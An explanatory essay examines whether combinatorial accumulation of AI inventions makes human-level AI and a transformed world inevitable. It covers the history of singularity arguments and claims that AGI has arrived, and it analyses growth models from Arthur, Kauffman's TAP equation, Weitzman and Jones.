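# Do accumulating AI inventions make human-level AI and a transformed world inevitable?

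## What the argument says and what "inevitable" can mean

The argument from accumulating inventions starts from the observation that people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly combine things that other people built before. Each new invention becomes one more part to combine with all the rest, so inventions should come faster and faster. The conclusion is that this process must end in machines as capable as people and in a transformed world. That conclusion goes far beyond the modest observation, and most of the disagreement is about the steps between them.

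### The terms

A *model*, in AI, is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a huge set of adjustable numbers instead of rules written by a programmer. *Training* is the process that sets those numbers. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how far off the output is, shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Compute* is the amount of calculation that training or running a model takes. It requires chips, electricity and money, so it strongly affects how fast AI developers can progress. An *AI agent* is a model working in a loop towards a goal that a person has set. It takes an action, such as running a program or searching the web, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action.

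*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Rival definitions differ mainly in how much they require. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for such systems, ranks generality in levels. The fourth level covers most human cognitive domains and the fifth covers all of them, so "most cognitive tasks" falls at about the fourth. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues take a well-educated adult as the standard and score AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities, from reasoning to hearing. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories, though that score is now old. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

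*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions that use people as the standard because, it argues, human cognition isn't meaningfully general. That may be a fair complaint about the word "general", but it does little to weaken the argument here, which needs only a comparison with people, whether or not their cognition is general.

A *transformed world* is one in which the economy and society have changed at least as much as they did in the Industrial Revolution, whether or not AGI caused the change. This is easily confused with AGI itself, and the $100 billion definition more or less treats them as the same thing. Hendrycks and colleagues separate the two. Their score measures mental abilities, and they warn that it does not directly predict automation or economic change.

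### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. New AI inventions are mostly combinations of older ones.
2. The stock of combinations grows ever faster, because each addition gives inventors more to combine.
3. This growth reaches human-level AI and transforms the world.
4. No realistic choice prevents it.

Told quickly, this sounds like one smooth slide. But each premise can be true while the next is false.

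A workshop with ten parts has 45 possible pairs, and one with twenty parts has 190, so the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Now suppose the staff have time to try only a few pairs a year, and one of those works. Every invention in the workshop is a combination, as the first premise requires, but the stock of working inventions grows by one a year instead of exploding.

Ever-faster growth also doesn't have to lead to any particular result, just as the even numbers go on forever without including seven. AI inventions could multiply rapidly, bringing better translation, image tools and advertising, while some ingredient of human-level intelligence stayed missing. The third premise also makes two claims, and the first can be true without the second. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that even very rapid progress in the laboratories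 could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work and workers have to decide when to trust the machines.

The gap before the fourth premise is the one people most often miss. Even if AI development will lead to AGI as long as everybody carries on as now, it doesn't follow that everybody will carry on. That depends on governments, companies, rivalry and fear, and a graph of inventions per year, however steep, contains no information about those. Conversely, AGI could be unavoidable and still arrive through slow work, without an explosion.

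### Three senses of "inevitable"

People who call AGI inevitable can mean quite different things, and the evidence they owe differs accordingly.

An event is inevitable in the *unstoppable* sense if it will happen whatever anyone does. Doctors can delay death and change its cause, for example, but they can't prevent it. To show that AGI is inevitable in this sense, someone would have to rule out every realistic way of preventing it, including ways nobody has tried.

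In a weaker sense, the *default* sense, an outcome is inevitable if it will happen unless people make a lasting effort to prevent it, as weeds take over a garden unless somebody keeps pulling them up. This sense is much easier to defend, since it needs only strong and persistent incentives to build AGI and no equally persistent resistance. But it concedes that sustained resistance could prevent AGI. Someone who thinks that a lasting worldwide effort could stop AGI, but that politicians will never manage one, believes in the default sense and has added a forecast about politicians. That forecast is often implicit in the word "realistic" in the fourth premise.

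The third sense, the *scripted* sense, is the most demanding: an event is inevitable when its timing and form are as settled as its occurrence. High tide at a given harbour is an example, because a printed table gives its hour and height a year ahead. The start-up Mechanize leans towards this view in an essay, where it argues that people barely control the order in which technologies arrive. For AGI, the scripted sense would mean that nobody's choices affect when it comes, who builds it or what it is like.

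### From Good to the AI companies

The conclusion is older than the reasoning about combinations, and its first defenders argued for it differently. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) started with a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's argument depends on machines that design machines, not on a growing stock of parts. He considered it "more probable than not", rather than certain, that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

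Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, changed the claim from a probability to a certainty. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," he wrote in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, and history would then reach "a kind of singularity", past which the world would be beyond human understanding. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has no earlier printed example of the word in this sense. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) counts the piece as the first published claim that the singularity is inevitable. It also notes that Vinge was surer of the outcome than of the technical process that would lead there, which he called "not important".

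Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) claimed that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and gave a reason. Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government were deathly afraid of the Singularity, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning one only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

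The essay is more careful than that line sounds. Vinge asserts the unstoppable sense and denies the scripted one: people are "the initiators", free to set the initial conditions and so to make the outcome less hostile. And even "unstoppable" hangs on the word "if". Vinge allowed that single nerve cells might compute far more than most researchers thought, in which case hardware progress could level off and nothing would ever "wake up". The weak point is the claim about competition, which the essay asserts and hardly argues for. Whether rivals can ever agree to hold back is a question about politics, and Vinge answers it in a couple of sentences. (As for timing, Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030, so that window is still open.)

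The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closest to an argument from accumulation. In Fisher and Severini's account, he accepts that any single technology speeds up and then levels off, but holds that each builds on those before it, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Kurzweil has called the result humanity's "destiny". The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more guarded. He thought the outcome depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, which he considered both likely but not guaranteed.

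The heads of AI companies talk in both ways. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2021 of a great and "unstoppable" future, and in June 2025 published a blog post titled "The Gentle Singularity" (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026 Altman was saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". Researchers featured in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, arguing that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Part of the disagreement is about what the word means. Vinge meant the creation of something more intelligent than people, whereas Axios uses it for the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development, which is a lower bar. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers "foothills of the singularity" and thinks AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, Axios (2026) reported in May. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sounds more like Good.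 In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. One can accept that forecast without believing that anything is inevitable.

Critics suspect that talk of inevitability serves the companies' interests. The AI Now Institute writes of a "veneer of inevitability" that keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. That may be so, but a claim can serve someone's interests and still be true. Fisher and Severini's point is harder to dismiss. They argue that if enough powerful competitors believe AGI is coming regardless, those competitors will race to build it first, and their belief will help make itself true. Such an outcome is inevitable only by default, since it depends partly on beliefs that people can change.

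### Whether AGI has already arrived

As of December 2026, AI systems do original research. Within ten days in November, they helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also reports a series of solved problems in combinatorics, some of them by a 16-year-old who ran a custom AI pipeline on a laptop. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The test puts an agent into unfamiliar environments without instructions, and the agent has to work out the goal. People still choose the research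 goals, check the results and run the data centres.

Some writers think this is already AGI, and some thought so before Astra. In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in a commentary in *Nature* that current language models qualify. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they say general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or superhuman ability, since no individual person would meet all those requirements. They sort the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the best models had already reached the first two.

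Opinion had changed quickly. Less than a year earlier, in a survey that the AI Now Institute cites, 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers had said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

The replies to Chen and colleagues mostly disputed the inference from behaviour to mind. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, says that the known mechanism by which a model generates text explains what it does without any need to suppose intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary's claim to functionalism, the theory that a mind should be judged by what it does. These are serious objections in the philosophy of mind, but they matter less to the question of inevitability, because a machine that does most cognitive work as well as people do could transform an economy whether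 or not it understands anything.

The gaps in what the systems can do matter more, above all their trouble learning as they go, which the Sydney researchers still found in July 2026. When Astra appeared, Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society observes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that some Australian specialists were not persuaded.

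If Chen and colleagues are right, AI has already reached human level, and half of the third premise is history. That would not show that AI had to reach human level, just as yesterday's rain in Leeds does not show that it had to rain. The fourth premise would have to be about something else, because nobody can prevent what has already happened. People could still choose how to use AGI and whether to build something stronger.

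The other half of the third premise, that AGI transforms the world, would look weaker, or at least slower to come true. If AGI existed by February 2026, it has been around for ten months without a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Either the transformation comes well after AGI, or AGI in this sense is not enough to cause it. A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that Chen and colleagues require too little of AGI, and that the AGI which transforms the world is still to come. But the defender must then say in advance which abilities that AGI would have, because otherwise "AGI transforms the world" becomes true by definition and predicts nothing.

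## How combining inventions can produce explosive growth

The core of the economist W. Brian Arthur's theory in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) is that inventors make new technologies out of old ones, and the new ones become parts for later inventions. An excerpt from the book, *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, uses the triode as an example. Lee de Forest made the triode in the early 1900s by adding a third electrode to a vacuum tube. He hoped it would amplify weak radio signals, but it didn't. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers, including de Forest, combined the triode with ordinary circuit components to make a working amplifier. A slightly different arrangement produced an oscillator, which generates radio waves of a single frequency. This made modern transmitters and receivers possible. In another circuit the triode worked as a switch. Engineers combined switches into logic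 circuits, and logic circuits into early computers.

Arthur uses "combination" loosely. Penicillin came from a mould, but turning it into a medicine took existing methods for isolating, purifying and delivering the active substance, so Arthur counts those methods as the technologies it arose from. He admits that choosing which methods to count is partly a matter of taste. Counterexamples to such a broad definition are hard to imagine. *An -ology of technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, asks whether anybody had seriously doubted that technologies arise from other technologies, and what the theory predicts.

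The theory's limits also matter for any argument about acceleration. Some new parts come from newly discovered natural phenomena, such as X-rays, rather than from existing technologies. And most new technologies never become parts of anything else (Arthur 2009, *Does Technology Evolve?*), so the stock of useful components grows more slowly than the stock of inventions.

Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak tested the idea on a computer in 2005. In Arthur's account, *An Experiment in Evolution*, the only technologies were logic circuits, which turn one pattern of ones and zeros into another. The program started with one simple circuit and a list of desired functions, such as adding two numbers. At each step it wired existing circuits together at random. Nearly all the results were useless, but when one matched a function on the list, the program kept it as a building block. After about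 250,000 steps, several runs had produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. Blind search had no realistic chance of finding this circuit, because more than 10^177,554 possible circuits have the same number of inputs and outputs, and only one of them adds correctly.

The program built complicated circuits by finding simpler ones first. When Arthur and Polak removed the intermediate functions from the list of wanted functions, the complicated circuits never appeared. Progress therefore required demand for the intermediate circuits as well as a growing stock of parts. Long stretches passed with hardly any change until the program found a key circuit, and then a burst of others that used it followed. The bursts couldn't go on forever, because the list of wanted functions was finite.

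### The adjacent possible

The *adjacent possible*, a term from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, is everything that someone can make in one step from what already exists. Kauffman's original 1996 definition, quoted in *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023), covered molecules that do not exist yet but are "one reaction step away from the actual". Later writers applied the term to ideas, products and web pages. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) explains that every novelty brings further things within a single step, so the adjacent possible expands as people explore it. People could make a stone axe with a handle 300,000 years ago, but not a train. The steam engine put trains within reach, and the first passenger trains were colliery locomotives pulling carriages designed for horses.

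An invention within reach won't necessarily be made, and researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict which ones will be. *Biocosmology* (2022), which Kauffman co-wrote, holds that nobody can state the next step of evolution in advance. Technology looks a little more predictable. Taalbi (2022), in *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible*, found that the links between existing Swedish products contain information about which kinds of product come next. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that the way patents describe technologies shifts before anyone first combines them.

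### The equation

Kauffman and several co-authors turned the theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) into an equation. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it in this form:

M(t+1) = M(t)(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ · C(M(t), i)

- M(t) is the number of different items at time step t. A million identical hammers count as one item.
- μ is the fraction of items that drop out of use in each step.
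- i is the number of items in a combination. The sign Σ means "add up the results", from pairs (i = 2) to the combination of everything at once (i = M(t)).
- C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M(t). Four items, for example, make six pairs.
- αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that yield a new item in one step.

Take the most generous case, with two items at the start, no losses (μ = 0) and success for every combination (α = 1). Two items make one pair, so the stock rises to 3. Three items make three pairs and one triple, which brings it to 7. Seven items make 120 combinations of two or more, and the stock reaches 127. The next total is 2^127 − 1, or about 10^38, and the one after that is far larger than the number of particles in the observable universe. (The sum includes the same pair again at every step, as if people got a new tool each time they reinvented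 the axe. Without the repeats the sequence is 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17, so this hardly matters.)

Suppose that only 1% of combinations succeed in each step. Two items then yield a hundredth of a new item per step, so the curve looks flat for a long time. The number of items explodes after about 85 steps. Growing from two items to three takes roughly 52 of those steps, growing from three to four takes 16, and growing from four to five takes six or seven.

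The waits shrink this fast because each new item at least doubles the number of combinations. The new item can be added to every existing combination to make another one. At the same success rate, twice as many combinations produce twice as many inventions per step, so the wait for the next invention falls by at least half. If the first wait is at most 100 steps, the second is at most 50 and the third at most 25, so the waits total less than 200 steps, however many items there are.

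Cortês and colleagues worked out how long blow-up takes for different settings, counting it as the moment when the stock passes ten billion items:

| Items at start | α | Loss per step (μ) | Steps to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 94 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0049 | 327 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | never |

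A hundredfold cut in the success rate makes the plateau about ninety times longer, but the blow-up still comes.

The rule that each invention halves the wait for the next depends on assuming that combining ten things is no harder than combining two. Cortês and colleagues also try a version in which each extra component makes success a hundred times less likely. In that version, going from 11 items to 12 speeds up invention by only about a fifth, rather than doubling its rate. Starting from two items with α = 1, the stock of inventions still grows explosively, but after 144 steps instead of 5.

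### When the stock dies out

Losses can prevent the explosion. With two items and α = 0.01, the stock gains 0.01 items per step and loses 2μ, so gains and losses balance when the loss rate μ is 0.005. Above that critical rate, the stock shrinks, which leaves fewer combinations and slows invention further until nothing remains. Below it, growth outruns the losses. Because the balance is unstable, even a loss rate of 0.004999, just below the critical value, delays the explosion only until step 686. A society that starts with ten items at the same α is safe from this collapse in the model, because its critical loss rate exceeds 100%.

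Real invention involves luck, which the equation leaves out. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, built a version in which items appear and vanish at random, and proved that the stock eventually either explodes or dies out. In ten simulated runs, each with ten items at the start and a 1% loss rate, seven exploded and three went extinct. Either outcome was possible until a run had around 100 items, after which explosion followed quickly.

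### Growth that gives no warning

People also improve things without combining them, as when a designer fixes a fault in last year's model. The two-scale variant of the equation adds a term for this, α₁ · M(t), and makes combinations much rarer. Cortês and colleagues set α₁ at 0.01 and the success rate for combinations at one in a million. The stock then grows by 1% per step for about 210 steps. At around 17 items, combinations become the main source of growth and the stock rises steeply.

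Until then growth is almost exactly exponential, so even an observer with perfect measurements at step 200 would find no sign of the coming explosion. Sceptics therefore can't cite a century of steady growth as proof that no explosion is coming, and nobody can use it to predict one, since an economy with no explosion ahead would also grow steadily.

### What infinity means here

No economy can contain infinitely many goods. In the step-by-step equation the numbers become absurdly large but stay finite, and only the continuous-time version reaches infinity on a definite date. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) conclude that the supposed singularities come from the continuous-time approximation, and that the dates are close to useless as forecasts. The predicted date depends heavily on where the data stop. They calculate that a forecast made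 in Charlemagne's time, from population figures up to AD 800, would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, while one made in Napoleon's time would have put it only 30 years ahead. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and got a singularity date of Friday, 13 November 2026. Within about a decade, the rate of population growth began to fall.

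Whether growth blows up can depend on how quickly old inventions lose their use. In the TAP equation, an invention stays equally useful for new combinations until it disappears. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, instead make inventions less likely to be reused as newer ones accumulate. If the chance of reuse falls exponentially, inventors in effect work only with recent inventions, and growth looks explosive at first but settles to a constant number of inventions per year. If the chance falls more slowly and old inventions always keep some chance of reuse, the blow-up can still happen, provided each new invention draws on enough earlier ones.

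### Fitting the equation to history

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, used the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. Average incomes hardly changed for most of history, then climbed steeply from about 1800. Koppl and colleagues think this needs no special cause, such as the ones historians have proposed, which include Calvinism, English institutions after 1688 and a new respect for commerce. In their account, people tinkered in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and eventually the number of combinations exploded. They consider it largely an accident that this happened in England around 1800.

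To test the idea, they had to convert the number of kinds of goods, M, into economic output. They used a standard formula in which world output depends on capital, labour and technology, and let M stand for technology. Their simulation starts in AD 1 with 50 kinds of goods (88 in one version) and allows inventors to combine at most four at a time. They chose settings that make the result track estimates of world gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, up to 2015.

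It does track them, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. The simulation needs nine values, three of which come from the economics literature, and the target is a simple shape, a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. Koppl and colleagues also feed in historical estimates of world population instead of simulating it, and those estimates already have that shape.

Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023) later extended the tests in *Explaining Technology* to US patents filed between 1835 and 2010 and to the growing complexity of manufactured goods. For patents, they count "descendants", which are the patents that cite a given patent, the patents that cite those, and so on. A few patents have enormous numbers of descendants and most have hardly any, and this distribution forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. According to ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the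 Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025), an essay by one of the team, the slope of that line is 1.30 for real patents and between 1.10 and 1.35 in simulations, depending on the settings. The match is reassuring, but it is not a demanding test, because the model can produce any slope in that range. It also tests how patents build on earlier ones rather than how fast inventions arrive.

The patent record is ambiguous about how fast inventions accumulate. Solé and colleagues fitted the years after 1980 with a curve that goes to infinity in 2027, though they warn that choosing the period is far from simple and that patent-office policy affects the counts. Bellina and colleagues fitted the years since 1900 with ordinary exponential growth, which does not reach infinity at any date.

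The test on manufactured goods is the weakest. In the model, goods acquire more component parts over time, and the team illustrates this with the development of the horse carriage into the modern car. The team says it lacks the data for a systematic test, as the economist Arthur Diamond (2026) notes in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, a long critique of the theory. As counterexamples, Diamond cites electric cars, which have fewer moving parts than petrol cars, and computers, whose makers have moved the work of many separate chips onto one.

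### The claim that the Anthropocene was inevitable

ProSocial World's essay argues that the theory makes the Anthropocene inevitable, meaning the period in which human activity dominates the Earth's environment. In its account, people combine tools, the number of combinations must eventually explode, and this growth brings industry, a vast population, pollution and exhausted resources. The essay adds that restricting innovation might not help. Even if technologies can die out, the process ends in explosion or extinction, never in a lasting balance.

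The mathematics is sound, but it assumes fixed success rates. In their 2018 paper, Koppl and colleagues consider the objection that rulers and thieves discourage inventors by seizing the gains from their inventions. They reply that even a very low success rate eventually leads to takeoff. This is true in that version of the model because it counts only net additions, so the stock of goods can never shrink. Once goods can disappear, a success rate may be too low to reach the critical level, and the stock can then die out, as it did in three of the ten runs by Steel and colleagues. The essay uses the version with losses to support inevitability, but in that version the stock can either explode or die out.

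Extinction looks unlikely for a large modern economy, and a defender of inevitability could reasonably argue that the explosion became unavoidable once people had enough tools. Even then, it would be inevitable only as long as people keep inventing at the assumed rate. "In the end" also leaves the timing open. And M only counts items, so a better paperclip adds as much to it as a machine with human-level intelligence would.

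### Diamond's criticism

Diamond calls the TAP equation a curve-fitting exercise. The GDP model sets the probability that a plausible combination succeeds at about 0.0006, and Diamond finds no evidence for that number apart from the good fit it gives. He objects most to the limit of four goods per combination, since even a pencil has five basic components: wood, paint, graphite, a metal band and an eraser.

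Diamond is right that the long wait before 1800 in the GDP model depends on limiting combinations to four goods. Steel and colleagues used the same limit and found that it barely changed their results, but in their model each extra component cuts the success rate a hundredfold, so large combinations hardly count. In the GDP model the success rate falls far more gently. With 50 goods, there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 of them. If Koppl and colleagues had applied their own formula to those combinations, it would have produced more than three million new goods in the first step, and the model would have put the Industrial Revolution in the time of Augustus.

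His other main objection is that the model leaves out inventors and entrepreneurs. He argues that success rates should vary with laws, funding, talent and persistence, and that by holding them fixed, Koppl and colleagues exclude human choice "not by observation or argument, but by assumption". He thinks the theory therefore can't explain why the Industrial Revolution happened first in England. He also doubts that the number of kinds of goods is a fair measure of technology. Henry Ford's assembly line was a great advance, but it produced millions of identical cars, and the iPhone replaced a phone, a music player and a camera with one device.

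The point about variety is strong because the GDP fit depends on treating M as technology. The point about people is harder to settle. Diamond describes determined individuals such as Steve Jobs and the potter Josiah Wedgwood, but Koppl and colleagues can answer that an average success rate already includes the occasional genius. Such stories also can't show how much later an invention would have come without the person credited with it. Diamond also prefers explanations that inventors and governments can act on, but an explanation's usefulness isn't evidence that it is true.

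### What the equation takes for granted

Much of the disagreement is about α. *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution* (Hordijk and Kauffman, 2022) describes it as the small probability that an arbitrary combination of goods gives a useful new one. This single number combines whether the parts fit together, whether somebody tries them, and whether the result is worth having.

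The 2018 paper addresses usefulness by counting only "value-enhancing" goods, on the grounds that people have no reason to make anything worse than what they already have. That seems reasonable, but the paper also keeps α constant as the stock grows, so the millionth good combines as fruitfully as the tenth. Arthur's observation that most technologies never become components suggests otherwise, and so does his experiment with Polak, where a combination counted only if it met a need on the list.

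Testing is a bigger problem. To keep α constant, inventors have to try the same share of all combinations however many there are. Fifty goods make 230,300 combinations of four, and a thousand goods make about 41 billion. A twentyfold increase in goods therefore requires about 180,000 times as much testing, and the equation doesn't account for that work.

The model also leaves out inventors. M depends on the existing stock, the success rates and the losses, but not on the number of inventors, their hours or their budgets. Cortês and colleagues suggest a future version in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations people can generate and test, but they leave open whether this would restrain the explosive growth. The economist Martin Weitzman had already put such a limit at the centre of his own model.

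## Why more combinations need not mean faster progress

Weitzman's model also begins with a stock of ideas that people combine. He compared this to an agricultural research station crossing existing plants to breed new varieties. Unlike in the TAP equation, testing a combination uses up resources. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) concluded that people soon have more possible ideas than they can process, so their capacity to process ideas ultimately limits growth, rather than the supply of them.

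### Weitzman's limit

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model. For combinations of two ideas, it works like this:

1. A stock of A ideas makes A(A − 1)/2 possible pairs. In each period, the latest ideas create H pairs that nobody has tried.
2. Society spends a fixed share s of its output Y on research and divides the money among the new pairs, so each pair gets sY/H.
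3. A pair becomes a useful idea with probability π, which rises with its funding. A pair with no funding yields nothing.
4. The number of useful new ideas is the number of pairs times the probability of success, or H · π(sY/H).

While pairs are scarce, each gets plenty of money, and more pairs mean more useful ideas. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the stock of ideas, which is faster than output grows, so the money per pair shrinks towards zero. For very small sums, the chance of success is proportional to the money, so π is roughly c · sY/H, where c is a constant. Multiplying by H gives the number of useful new ideas, c · s · Y. This depends only on the research budget, sY, and the chance of success per unit of money, c, so adding more pairs no longer increases it.

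*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, gives a numerical example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. With these added, there are 6,076 untested pairs, which yield another 61 ideas. A few rounds later there are 1.6 million untested pairs, and one round after that there are 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, the United States, with a GDP of $21 trillion in 2020, could have tested 21 million pairs a year by spending its whole output on research. That is more than enough to test the 1.6 million pairs, but it covers fewer than one in seven of the 153 million. From then on, 21 million tests yield 210,000 useful ideas a year, however many pairs remain untested.

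Weitzman's economy keeps growing after it reaches the limit. Useful ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more research, so growth settles at a steady percentage rate. This depends on c staying the same. As the essay explains, Weitzman also considered cases in which combining ideas gets harder over time, which can stop growth, and cases in which it gets easier, which can produce a singularity.

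Even steady growth isn't guaranteed. In Tsur and Zemel's model, society chooses its research budget instead of spending a fixed share on research. Long-run growth then requires both enough capital at the start and a return on investment high enough to overcome people's impatience. An economy that starts with too little capital eventually stagnates, even though it still has plenty of untested combinations.

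### How good the best combination is

There are far more possible combinations than useful ones. The economist Paul Romer pointed out that a children's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. When Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, fellow economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't like "chicken ice cream". Jones (2022) tells this story in *Recipes and Economic Growth* and builds a model around the problem.

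Charles Jones treats usefulness as a matter of degree. The light bulb was valuable because it was better than the candle, and hardly at all because it gave people a second source of light. In his model, each combination, or "recipe", has a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses only the best recipe found so far. Jones asks how quickly the best recipe improves as people try more of them.

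Suppose people have tried K recipes, and the next one is as likely to be the best as any of them. The chance that it sets a new record is then about 1/K. Similarly, in a stable climate, after 1,000 days of measurements, the chance that tomorrow will be the hottest day yet is about one in 1,000.

Now suppose that productivity has an exponential tail, which means that the share of recipes better than some level x is e^(−x). (The average recipe then scores 1.) For the best recipe so far, Z, that share is also the chance that the next try beats it, so the two can be set equal:

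e^(−Z) = 1/K, and therefore Z = ln K

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the number of tries adds about 0.69 to the best result, however many tries came before.

With ten components, each of which a recipe can include or leave out, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible recipes (counting the empty one). With 20 components there are 1,048,576. The typical best result rises from 6.9 to 13.9, so about a thousand times as many tries merely double it. (The exact average is about 0.6 higher in both cases, so it slightly less than doubles.)

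Each new component doubles the number of recipes, and each doubling adds 0.69 to the best result. The best result therefore grows only in proportion to the number of components, even though the number of recipes grows exponentially. In Jones's model, productivity still grows at a steady percentage rate if researchers keep adding components at a steady percentage rate, which happens because the number of researchers grows.

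That conclusion assumes people evaluate every recipe. Going from 20 components to 21 takes about another million evaluations, and going from 40 to 41 takes about another trillion. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that this assumption conflicts with Weitzman's model. If every evaluation used real resources, the number of evaluations could grow only about as fast as the economy. The best result would then rise by roughly equal steps, and progress would slow because each step would be a smaller percentage of what people already had.

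According to the essay, Jones avoids this by assuming that researchers sort through the possibilities at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own work similarly, saying that useless combinations hardly ever entered his mind. But researchers who can ignore bad combinations among a few hundred ideas may not be able to do so among a few hundred thousand, and Jones's steady growth requires them to keep doing so indefinitely as ideas accumulate.

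### If excellent combinations are less rare

The logarithm comes from assuming an exponential tail, in which excellent recipes are extremely rare. With a fat tail, they are less rare, and the best result grows much faster. In one example of a Pareto distribution, the share of recipes better than x is 1/x². Setting this share equal to 1/K gives a best result of Z = √K after K tries. Ten components then give a best result of 32, and 20 components give 1,024. Each doubling of the number of tries multiplies the best result by about 1.4 instead of adding a fixed amount.

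An earlier version of the paper, Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), gives results for several distributions. The table's middle column compares the typical best result from 20 components with that from 10, using a simple version of each distribution. The last column assumes that the number of components grows at a steady percentage rate and that people evaluate every recipe.

| Distribution of quality | Best result, 20 components against 10 | Long-run growth of the best result |
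|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | 1.3 times | Equal steps, so percentage growth fades |
| Normal (bell curve) | 1.5 times | Steady percentage |
| Exponential | 2 times | Steady percentage |
| Lognormal | 5 times | Ever-rising percentage |
| Pareto (fat tail) | 32 times | Explosive |

The difference between the normal and lognormal rows matters most. The sum of many small independent contributions tends to follow a normal distribution, while their product tends to be lognormal. So even if people could evaluate every combination, growth would stay steady if the parts of an invention add to its quality and speed up if they multiply it.

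Nobody has measured the tail directly, and past economic growth doesn't show whether it is fat or thin, because a fat tail with a modest increase in tries and a thin tail with a combinatorial increase both produce steady growth. Jones proposes an indirect test. With a fat tail, each valuable new idea is a large improvement, so a constant number per year is enough for steady growth. With a thin tail, the improvements are small, so the number per year has to keep rising. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fit the fat-tailed model. But the annual numbers of patents and academic papers have risen a lot over time, and Jones counts this in favour of thin tails. This is only weak evidence, since patent-office policy affects the counts.

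### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Inventors rely on recombination more than they used to. Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas (2013) that found the share of US patents combining existing technologies in a new way rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. If having more technologies to combine made invention easier, each researcher should be achieving more.

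Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that research productivity fell sharply across the industries, products and firms they studied. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. To keep it going, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed about the same, research productivity fell by more than 94%.

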